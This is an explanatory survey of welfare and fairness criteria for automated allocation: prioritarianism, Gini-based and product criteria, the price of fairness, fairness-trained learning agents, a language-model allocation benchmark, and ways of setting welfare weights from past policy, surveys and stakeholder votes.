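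D'Aspremont and Gevers explain that Harsanyi treats dislike of inequality and dislike of risk as the same attitude, which opens his position to another objection. Someone might happily gamble with their own prospects and still object to a policy that gives everything to one of two people, because the loser of a private gamble chose to take it. Harsanyi can answer that the observer accepts the gamble on everyone's behalf. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how far a hypothetical agreement can justify a policy, which impartiality does not settle either.

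### Priority, equality and levelling down

Between the sum and the minimum lies *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave it its best-known statement, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it into a method for judging policies. Its general formula is

W(u) = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g rises more and more slowly as the score increases. Square roots and logarithms both have this shape, and the power means with p below 1 give the same rankings as formulas of this type.

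Parfit compared being badly off to being at high altitude. People on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian cares about how much a person has, regardless of what others have, and so accepts separability. An egalitarian, who thinks it bad in itself that some people have less than others, has reason to reject separability and may prefer a generalised Gini criterion.

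The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have raised a difficult objection to the priority view, based on decisions that affect only one person. Suppose a patient can have either a treatment with an equal chance of bringing 1 or 10 units of benefit, or one that brings 5 for certain. The gamble has the higher expected benefit, 5.5. But if g is the square root, the gamble's value under the priority view is (1 + 3.16)/2 = 2.08, and the certain treatment's value is 2.24. A prioritarian doctor would thus refuse the patient the treatment with the higher expected benefit, although nobody else is involved and nobody would be worse off than anyone else.

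A prioritarian could reply by applying g to each person's expected benefit, so that the gamble wins. Adler prefers to apply g to actual outcomes and accept the result, arguing that the patient who ends up with 1 is badly off and the doctor should care about that. Both replies are coherent, but they commit the prioritarian to different policies whenever outcomes are uncertain.

Egalitarians face the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, then reducing everyone to the level of the worst off would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. In Parfit's example, blinding the sighted would remove an inequality between them and the blind, but many people see nothing good in this.

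The best reply, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has defended, is that equality is one value among several. An egalitarian can say that levelling down is better in one respect and much worse overall, and never recommend it. The generalised Gini criterion shows that this position is consistent. With three groups and weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, its value equals the average benefit multiplied by one minus the *Gini coefficient*, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Inequality lowers the value of an option, but so does taking something from anyone, because all the weights are positive. (With these particular weights, A, B and C all score exactly 5.)

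The objection does apply to a designer who minimises inequality and nothing else. Chen and Hooker include the Gini coefficient and several similar measures in their survey of fairness criteria, and recommend them only where equality itself is the main goal. Used alone, any of these measures would rank (1, 1, 1) above (7, 6, 4). Temkin's reply does not help this designer, whose formula contains no other value that could outweigh equality.

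### Aversion to inequality that depends on the level of welfare

Under both the power means and the generalised Gini criteria, the ranking of the options also stays the same if every score halves. Some medical ethicists think the ranking should change. Hospitals normally give a good deal of priority to the sickest patients, but under many guidelines they should save as many lives as possible in a disaster. For example, the primary goal of New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic was to save the most lives.

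Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, propose a criterion that behaves in this way. A simple switch between two rules would not work, because following either rule can remove the condition for using it. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 30% and 60%, and the ventilator multiplies either chance by 1.5. The hospital maximises the average chance in a crisis and the lowest chance otherwise, and it defines a crisis as welfare below 50%. If it declares a crisis, it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient. Welfare is then the average chance, (30% + 90%)/2 = 60%, so there is no crisis. If it doesn't declare a crisis, it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient. Welfare is then the lowest chance, 45%, so there is a crisis.

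Their solution is to make the level of welfare and the criterion depend on each other. The criterion takes the lowest value that a weighted average of the scores can have within a permitted set of weights. If only equal weights are permitted, this is the ordinary average, and if all weights are permitted, it is the lowest score. The permitted set grows as welfare rises, and the welfare that determines the set must equal the welfare that results from it. In their simplest version, scores run from 0 to 1 and welfare v satisfies

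v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest,

so that v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

The effect is easy to see if the benefits in the housing example stand for chances of survival instead.

| Chance of survival that a score of 10 represents | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.438 | 0.486 | 0.500 | C |
| 70% | 0.345 | 0.355 | 0.350 | B |
| 50% | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.250 | A |

Every row uses the same formula, which treats the three groups symmetrically, but each option ranks first in one row. As prospects get worse, weight shifts from the worst off to the average.

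The criterion's key condition is that a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one should still prefer it when everyone's welfare shrinks by the same proportion. Triage guidelines are evidence that many doctors and officials accept something like this condition, but not that they are right to. The guidelines may also have a simpler explanation. In the model that Echenique and colleagues use for a whole population, a severe shortage leaves some of the frailest patients untreated under any policy. The lowest chance of survival is then the same whatever the hospital does, so the choice between policies depends only on the average. A fixed mixture of average and minimum would therefore lead to the same choice, without any change in the aversion to inequality.

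They also work out the opposite condition, under which priority for the worst off increases as welfare falls. Their example is governments that responded to crises by moving education money to programmes for vulnerable students. Protecting the weakest first seems reasonable when money is short, and so does saving as many people as possible when ventilators are short. An impartial designer has to decide which kind of case the system is facing.

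### Expected outcomes or actual outcomes

When an option has uncertain results, the designer must decide whether to apply the criterion before or after averaging over them. Suppose a system serves two users and tosses a coin between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expected outcome is (0.5, 0.5), which is equal, but one user always ends up with 1 and the other with 0.

Fan and colleagues judge policies by their actual outcomes, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair every time it runs. They compare the coin toss with a policy that gives both users slightly less than 0.5 for certain, such as 0.49. The coin toss has the higher product of expected outcomes, 0.25 against 0.24, but the product of its actual outcomes is always zero because one user gets zero whichever way the coin lands.

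In their paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues reply that maximising the expected welfare of actual outcomes cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare criterion is not linear, and that designers must apply the criterion to expected returns instead. The lack of linearity explains why the two approaches disagree, but it doesn't show which is fair. Their own method also fits poorly with this reply, because it rewards each step by the amount it adds to welfare, and their theorem shows that this maximises the expected welfare of actual outcomes.

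The economist Peter Diamond's example of twins, only one of whom can have a benefit, shows the appeal of each view. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a version with a third policy, under which either both twins benefit or neither does. The table applies a generalised Gini criterion with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by expected outcomes | Value by actual outcomes | Average of the two |
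|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour the first twin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin for the benefit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people who prefer the coin toss to favouritism think that sharing the same fate is fairer still. The coin toss is no better than favouritism when judged by actual outcomes, and as good as a shared fate when judged by expected outcomes. Ben-Porath and colleagues, who developed this version of the example, suggest averaging the values from these two views, which gives the intuitive order. But the average needs its own justification, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each view.

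The disagreement affects whether designers have reason to randomise. In their work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues prove that for any concave criterion some randomised policy does at least as well as every deterministic one, and they argue that randomising can make a system fairer. This argument depends on applying the criterion to expected outcomes. If the criterion is applied to actual outcomes instead, the value of tossing a coin between two policies is the average of their values, so it can't exceed the value of the better policy.

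The choice between the two views matters less when a system makes many small decisions. If it tosses a fair coin a hundred times to decide which of two users gets one unit, each user will usually end up with between 40 and 60 units, so the actual outcome is close to the expected one. But a patient who loses a lottery for a donated lung may not get another chance. For decisions like that, the designer has to choose between the two views or explain how to combine them.

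### The period that counts

The hundred tosses divide the benefits roughly evenly only if the designer counts them together, because each toss gives one user everything. To apply a criterion, the designer therefore has to choose a period over which to add up each person's benefits before comparing them.

Siddique and colleagues give an example in which one user has already received 10 and the other 0. The system can now give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5), and the criterion is a generalised Gini with a weight of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger. If the criterion is applied only to the next step, (0, 10) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and (5, 5) scores 5, so the system should share equally. If it is applied to the totals, which are (10, 10) and (15, 5), the scores are 10 and 7, so the system should give everything to the user who has received nothing so far.

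Under the sum criterion, the past makes no difference because it adds the same 10 units to each option's total. Under the product criterion, as under the Gini criterion, counting the past changes the ranking. On the next step alone, (5, 5) wins by 25 to 0, but when the past counts, (0, 10) wins by 100 to 75. Both ways of counting treat the two users symmetrically, so impartiality can't determine whether the past should count.

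How much of people's past the system should consider depends on what it distributes. Fan and colleagues mention an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. It makes sense for the assistant to remember whose favourite it bought last week. Prioritarians often judge how well off someone is over their whole life, so someone who has had many good years has a weaker claim to further benefits. That may be a reason to offer a scarce organ to a younger patient, but it is a poor reason to withhold painkillers from an old one who is suffering now.

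The record also leaves out whatever happened outside the system. If a housing programme starts counting on the day it opens, an applicant who has slept rough for ten years and one who lost a home last week both begin at zero. If the programme counts only the benefits it provides, it treats them alike from then on, and the department must decide whether their earlier lives should matter.

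## How much does the criterion change what automated systems do?

In the housing example, changing the criterion alone changed which option won. The effect in a working system could be smaller, because one option may come first, or nearly first, under every criterion the designers are considering. A system that learns by trial and error may also fail to find the option that its criterion ranks highest. Researchers have studied the effect in simulated tasks, a simulated economy and language models that assign work.

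### Agents that learn from different criteria

In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues trained two versions of each of three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). One version maximised the average of the objectives, and the other maximised a generalised Gini criterion in which each weight was half the one before it. The tasks were to conserve sea otters and abalone, control the traffic lights at a four-way junction, and share a network's bandwidth among 16 computers.

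How strongly the halving rule counts against inequality depends on the number of objectives. With two species, the lower score counts twice as much as the higher one. With four roads, the lowest score counts 8 times as much as the highest, and with 16 computers it counts 32,768 times as much.

The criterion changed the results as expected. In the conservation task, the Gini versions kept the two species in better balance and the scarcer one at a higher density, but the average density was lower. At the traffic lights, they spread the waiting more evenly among the roads, but cars waited longer on average. The increase was modest, since even with the Gini versions the average wait was shorter than with a fixed light cycle whose timing the researchers had optimised.

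In their paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues add another kind of agent. They train it to maximise the plain total, then steer it without retraining. A second, smaller network estimates how much each action would add to the Gini score, given what each objective has received so far. The system multiplies the agent's probability of taking action a by exp(λQ(a)), where Q(a) is the estimate on a standardised scale, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting λ to 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the agent would take two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and Q is higher by 1 for the second, setting λ to 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.6 and 0.4.

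The table gives results for two tasks. In one, the agent collects three kinds of resource in a maze of four rooms. In the other, it harvests apples, melons, berries and wheat, which grow back at different rates. The figures are averages over ten training runs for the maze and five for the harvest.

| Task and algorithm | What the agent maximises | Total reward | Lowest objective | Highest objective |
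|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, PPO | Sum | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms, PPO | Sum, then steered | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms, PPO | Generalised Gini | 280 | 57 | 146 |
| Harvest, PPO | Sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvest, PPO | Sum, then steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvest, PPO | Generalised Gini | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| Harvest, A2C | Sum | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Harvest, A2C | Sum, then steered | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
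| Harvest, A2C | Generalised Gini | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |

With PPO, the criterion changed the outcome a great deal. In the harvest task, the agent that maximised the sum got almost all its reward from a single crop, while the Gini agent got a substantial amount from all four. The Gini agent's total reward was about 3% lower than the sum agent's in the maze and 31% lower in the harvest task.

With A2C, the criterion made almost no difference in the harvest task, and both versions relied on one crop. PPO found a policy with a higher Gini score, so A2C had failed to find the kind of policy that scores higher on the criterion it was trained with. A designer who chooses an equitable criterion therefore still has to check what the trained system does.

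The steered agents look like the best of both worlds, because in the harvest task they were more balanced than the agents they started from and also had higher totals. Siddique and colleagues take this to mean that steering improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency. But if the original PPO agent had really maximised the total, no amount of steering could have raised it from 700 to 804. A more likely explanation is that the agent had settled on a poor policy and almost any push in a sensible direction would have helped. Steering also did very little for the worst-off crop, whose reward rose from 0.01 to 0.03. (It did better in the conservation task, where the steered agents protected the scarcer species best of all.)

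### When the measure of fairness is the criterion itself

In their work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues compared three new learning methods with three existing ones, PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope. The tasks were the otters and abalone, the online store with seven products, and the grid with gold, gems and stones. For each method, they reported the total reward, the lowest and highest objectives, the Gini score, and the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the objectives divided by their average. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tasks, and the researchers concluded that these methods find fairer solutions.

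The paper defines a policy as fairer if it scores higher on the Gini criterion. The new methods train agents to maximise that criterion, and the existing ones don't. The result therefore shows that the training worked, which is useful to know because training sometimes fails, as it did for A2C in the harvest task. But the result is not evidence that the Gini criterion is a good account of fairness, because a researcher who preferred the product criterion could train and score agents on that instead and find that they were fairer too.

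The other measures are less circular, but they gave conflicting results in the grid task. The method with the best Gini score also had higher variation between the resources, because it collected more in total and especially more of its most plentiful resource. The paper's later summary, that the new methods consistently had the lowest variation, is inconsistent with this result. PCN and GPI-LS had low variation but performed poorly overall.

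For example, with Gini weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the outcome (5, 5, 5) scores 5.0 and (5, 6, 12) scores 6.7. The coefficient of variation is 0 for the first and 0.40 for the second, yet the second is preferable on efficiency grounds because it is better on two objectives and worse on none. The higher variation in the grid task therefore does not necessarily mean that the method performed worse, since an agent can achieve low variation by collecting very little of anything.

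Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by publishing the whole outcome vector, so that readers can apply whichever criterion they prefer. The 2020 paper does this for otters and abalone, but it gives only summary measures for its 16 computers, so readers cannot find the outcome for the third-worst-served computer, for example.

### A learned tax policy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used reinforcement learning to design the entire income tax policy of a simulated economy. Four or ten workers with different skills gather resources, trade them and build houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers also learn, so they change how they work whenever the planner changes the taxes.

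The researchers tried two objectives for the planner. The first was equality multiplied by productivity. The second, which they call utilitarian, was the average of the workers' utilities, weighted by the inverse of each worker's pre-tax income. A worker who earns half as much as another counts twice as much, so this objective, unlike a plain sum of utilities, gives extra weight to the poor.

In one version of the economy with four workers, the planner's taxes scored 12% higher on equality times productivity, and 8% higher on the weighted average, than taxes from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Here, too, the planner was scored on the quantity it was trained to maximise, but the comparison is more even than the one between the Gini methods and their rivals, because Saez's formula is also meant to maximise social welfare. In a simpler economy with one time step, the planner arrived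 at the same taxes as the formula. The formula did worse in the more complex economy because it ignores trade and other interactions between workers. Workers there also learned to move income between years to reduce their tax.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about searching for a good policy than about choosing a criterion. It shows that two tax systems designed to promote welfare can differ noticeably in how well they do it. It provides little guidance on what a real government should do, and Zheng and colleagues state that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. The method compares billions of designs, which is only possible in a simulation, and the simulated workers lack most of the choices and costs that real people face.

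### The price of fairness

The Gini agents gave up 3% of the total in one task and 31% in another. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how large such a loss can be. They define the *price of fairness* as

(highest possible total − total under the fair criterion) / highest possible total.

In the housing example, option A has the highest total, 21. The product criterion selects B, whose total of 17 is 19% (4/21) lower than A's. The minimum criterion selects C, whose total of 15 is 29% lower than A's.

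A different example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose four customers share a data link with a capacity of 2, and no customer can use a speed above 1. Customers 1 and 2 use one unit of capacity per unit of speed, while customers 3 and 4 have poor connections and use two.

| Criterion | Speeds of customers 1 to 4 | Total speed | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0% |
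| Product | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Minimum | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 33% |

The sum criterion gives nothing to the customers who need more capacity to reach the same speed. The product criterion gives everyone the same capacity, and the minimum criterion gives everyone the same speed. All three criteria are impartial between the customers.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that with n people the price of the product criterion is at most

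1 − (2√n − 1)/n,

and the price of leximin, the minimum criterion with its tie-breaking rule, is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

For four people the limits are 25% and 36%, so the data link is a worst case for the product criterion. For 100 people they are 81% and 96%. The limit for the product criterion exists because moving from the option it chooses to any other brings percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less, which restricts how much larger the other option's total can be. In the example, moving to the sum criterion's choice doubles the speed of two customers and takes everything from the other two, so the changes are +100%, +100%, −100% and −100%, which add up to zero. The formula for the product criterion is exact when n is a square number, such as 4 or 100, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact limits for every n.

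The theorem requires that everyone's best attainable score be the same and that options can be mixed, for instance by choosing between them at random. The housing example meets neither condition, and its losses in total welfare of 19% and 29% exceed the theorem's limits of 18% and 25% for three groups.

Without mixing, a fair criterion can sacrifice almost all of the total welfare, even with only two people. If the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), the last ranks highest under both fair criteria, although its total is 98% lower than that of either alternative. If the system can toss a coin between the first two, and the designer applies the criterion to expected rather than actual outcomes, each person can expect 0.5 and none of the total is lost.

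The word "price" is also not neutral, since it treats the total as what matters and fairness as what reduces it. One could equally calculate what is lost by maximising the total. On the data link, customers 3 and 4 lose 100% of their service. Bertsimas and colleagues themselves give an example in which ignoring fairness prevented savings. Delays cost United States airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had developed many scheduling methods that could have reduced that cost dramatically. Most were never used, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off than before.

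### Language models as allocators

Someone who asks a language model to share out a resource may never state a criterion. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour efficiency or equality when the two conflict. In each run, a language model assigns 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The questions come from two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of finding and combining facts. If a recipient gets a question wrong, the allocating model assigns it again, up to a fixed number of tries, so a run takes about 100 rounds. The researchers built 63 runs, grouping questions so that the same recipients tend to do well throughout.

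The benchmark treats each question as a job, so a recipient with more questions is better off. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient gets, so 1 means equal shares. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on the length of the answers. The overall score is equality multiplied by efficiency. After every round, the allocator receives the current efficiency and inequality.

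The researchers tested 20 models and several simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: recipient with the fewest questions so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
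| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models distributed the questions less equally than random choice did, and 15 had a lower overall score. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency and put the group's output ahead of equality.

The models allocated quite unequally but gained surprisingly little efficiency by doing so. The most efficient model scored 69.5 on efficiency, while a simple rule scored 122.2. Compared with the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest questions, GPT-5-High was 14% more efficient but less than half as equal. A competent allocator that maximized only output would have been much more efficient.

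Part of the explanation seems to be poor judgment about the recipients. The allocator starts with a public rating of each one, and Shi and colleagues found that several models with strong reputations as chatbots kept relying on these ratings despite contrary results, giving work to highly rated recipients with mediocre returns. The researchers also gave the allocator only the three most recent turns of history, which may have made it harder to learn who was doing well. Unequal allocations can therefore come from a preference for efficiency or from mistakes about who is efficient, and the benchmark does not fully separate the two.

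The overall score has its own weakness, because it can reward a rule that ignores equality. Shi and colleagues multiply the two measures so that an allocator can't do well by pursuing one at the complete expense of the other, but the rule that pursues returns alone still outscores every model despite an equality of only 0.25.

Small changes to the instructions had clear effects. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning lowered its equality from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. The researchers also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised equality by 0.08 on average. Appeals to evidence and social norms raised it by 0.03, and presenting fairness as valuable in itself raised it by 0.02. Efficiency usually fell, by 7.3 points on average for the rewards and 6.3 for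 the threats. The effects varied widely between models. Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's equality by 0.23, to about 0.72, while promising rewards made DeepSeek-V3.1 less equal.

These results don't show how a language model would rank a housing department's applicants. The recipients are programs, which don't benefit from an extra question and have no needs. An equal number of questions is therefore a natural standard of equality for them, but applicants for housing differ in how badly they need it, so equal shares would often be unfair. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

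Sensitivity to instructions is more likely to matter in practice, because anyone who deploys a language model has to write instructions for it. An agency whose prompt never mentions efficiency or equality will still get some balance between them, and that balance can shift when the wording changes. A manager who asks for shorter answers to save money could unintentionally make the allocation less equal.

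## Whose values set the weights?

An instruction to a language model can shift the weights by accident, but people also set them on purpose. A designer can choose them directly, infer them from past decisions, survey the public, let the affected groups vote, or follow a government's instructions. Each method requires someone to decide whose judgment counts.

### Designers

Designers often choose weights for convenience, and economists often choose welfare criteria in much the same way. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, calls his own criteria "pragmatic" because he bases them partly on guesses about society's values, studies of what people prefer, and what is easy to analyse. He worries that the results are often remote from what people want. Research on income tax, for example, largely assumes that people have the same preferences about work and consumption and differ only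 in earning power. This keeps the mathematics manageable but assumes away much of the disagreement that a welfare criterion is supposed to handle. Manski also warns that some economists may pick a criterion because it justifies a policy they already favour.

The economist Paul Samuelson thought that economists could legitimately work out what follows from different values, including values they do not hold. On this view, society supplies the values but has seldom written them down. For example, the term "general Welfare" appears twice in the United States Constitution without a definition.

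Other designers, like the developers who lowered the weight on brevity to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, try several sets of weights and keep the one that performs best. They need a measure of performance to do this, and that measure already depends on a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

The choice of search method also involves values. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares methods that build priorities into the search with methods that first map the undominated options and apply priorities afterwards. Both reliably find undominated options, so Champion argues that the choice between them depends on other factors. Searching with fixed priorities takes less computation if the designer wants a single answer. Mapping the options first gives finer control over the trade-off and adapts more easily to new data.

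Suppose a housing programme can give two groups benefits of (10, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 10). With weights of w and 1 − w, (4, 4) always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. A designer who tries every pair of weights and shows the housing department only the winners will never show it (4, 4).

Champion thinks it reasonable for decision makers to fix their priorities in advance if they have clear ones, and otherwise to look at the options first. But an official who looks first can see which option helps a friend and choose weights that select it.

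### Past decisions

An agency's decisions about whom to help give some evidence of its weights, even if it has never stated them. If a grant would bring 6 units of benefit to one household and 3 to another, and the agency ranks the two equally, it is treating a unit of benefit to the second household as worth twice as much. Without the benefit figures, nobody could tell whether an agency that ranks a household first gives its benefit more weight or just expects the grant to do more good there.

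Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this reasoning to PROGRESA, a programme that the Mexican government started in 1997 to give cash to poor households. The programme ranked households by a poverty score. Its administrators chose at random which of 506 villages would join first, so the researchers could estimate how the money affected consumption, child sickness and school absence in different kinds of household. They took the value of helping household i to be

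wᵢ × (a + b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + b₃Δ₃ᵢ),

where wᵢ is the household's welfare weight, the Δs are the three effects, the bs are the weights on those effects, and a is the value of giving the money regardless of them. They then looked for the weights that made the programme's ranking most likely.

Some results in the table are logarithms, so 0 means no difference and a positive number means a higher priority or weight. The last column comes from the researchers' 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

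| Household | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 ranking | Residents' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One more member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar non-indigenous households, but the money also raised their consumption more. After allowing for this, the researchers found that a benefit to an indigenous household counted only about 0.84 times as much as the same benefit to another household. The priority therefore seems to reflect larger benefits rather than favouritism. However, this finding depends on how consumption is measured. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, which counts equal percentage gains equally. When the researchers used consumption itself, the implied weight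 was higher for indigenous households than for others.

Health and schooling account for less than 1% of the programme's implied value, even though its official documents emphasise both. Parents decide how to use the money, and in this model a weight of zero on schooling means valuing it exactly as parents do. The low share therefore doesn't show that the officials didn't care about children. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise.

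The method requires the analyst to assume that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much officials value it. Here, those characteristics included the number of older men and younger women in the household. If officials cared about something nobody recorded, such as visible hardship, the analyst may mistake that concern for a preference about outcomes. Officials may also have misjudged who would benefit, in which case the implied weights aren't the ones they would have endorsed.

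A bigger danger is that past decisions may have been unjust. If officials had discriminated by race and the analyst left race out of the model, the discrimination could look like a preference about income. A designer who copied the weights into a new system would then continue the discrimination.

Björkegren and colleagues suggest using the method to audit a policy by comparing its implied values with those people say they hold. They describe the programme's welfare weights as similar to the residents', but the two differ sharply on education. Under the programme's weights, a benefit to a household whose head had finished middle school counted about half as much as the same benefit to one whose head had not, compared with about 94% as much under the residents' weights.

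### Surveys of the public

Asking people directly avoids copying old decisions. An early example is *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers wanted to break the ties according to public values.

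The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online what a kidney policy ought to consider, and kept the three most common kinds of answer: age, health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably helped it reach 80 mentions. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight fictional patients. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ is patient i's score.

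| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
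| 70, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

These scores measure agreement but are easily misread as measures of importance. The first patient's score is about four times the second's, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first. This does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient, the gap between the scores would be enormous.

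Freedman and colleagues recognise this problem and use the scores only to break ties, so a high score can never reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. In their simulations, nearly equal scores in the same order gave almost the same results, but the order had a large effect. The standard software matched about 62% of patients of every type, while the new version matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all the change was among patients with hard-to-match blood types. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that this method will always save the first patient in the table over the young heavy drinker, although by the model's estimate about 9% of people would choose the drinker.

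Later studies have raised doubts about whether people have settled weights for a survey to find. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues gave people the same kidney-allocation cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers to cases on which nearly everyone agreed, but in contested cases an average of 10–18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual choice. Most answers were therefore stable even in contested cases, but those are the cases for which a designer most needs a survey.

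Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about similar choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum of the raw facts can't represent. For instance, someone might ignore drinking below a certain level but count it heavily above that. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people work out their values while answering, so a survey that asks each question once may record answers they would later change.

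The number of questions per person also limits which welfare criteria a designer can use. Suppose a city makes two decisions, and half its residents are satisfied with each. If every resident answers a question about only one decision, the city can't tell whether each resident is satisfied with exactly one decision, or half are satisfied with both and the rest with neither. Total satisfaction is the same in both cases, but the second is much less equal.

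*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total utility, but not to apply a criterion that penalises unequal utilities. Two comparisons per person are enough for both. Developers of language models typically collect comparisons without recording who made them, so they may rule out an equitable criterion without having considered whether to use one.

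### Votes by the people involved

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, focused on the people who take part in a service rather than the general public. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. It wanted software that would share the food more fairly, because 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. But sending food to the neediest places can mean longer drives for the volunteers.

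The researchers worked for a year with 23 participants: staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and a computer built a model of their views. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whichever version represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A *Borda count* then combines the rankings by giving m − 1 points for first place among m options, m − 2 for second, and so on. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

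Borda counting has the same weakness as scaling scores from 0 to 1, because the result can depend on an option that nobody ranks first. Suppose one voter ranks three organisations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. b wins with 3 points, ahead of a with 2 and c with 1. If c withdraws, a and b tie. The count also treats every step in a ranking as equally large, so a voter who is almost indifferent has as much influence as one who cares deeply.

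The participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions: three staff, five from recipient organisations, five volunteers and two donors. The donors would have 13% of the total vote if each person had one vote, and 25% if the four groups had equal votes. With equal group votes, each donor's vote would count two and a half times as much as that of each person from a recipient organisation.

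The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they had no vote under either rule. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers expected them to know little about how the service worked, so employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests. This was practical for a first trial.

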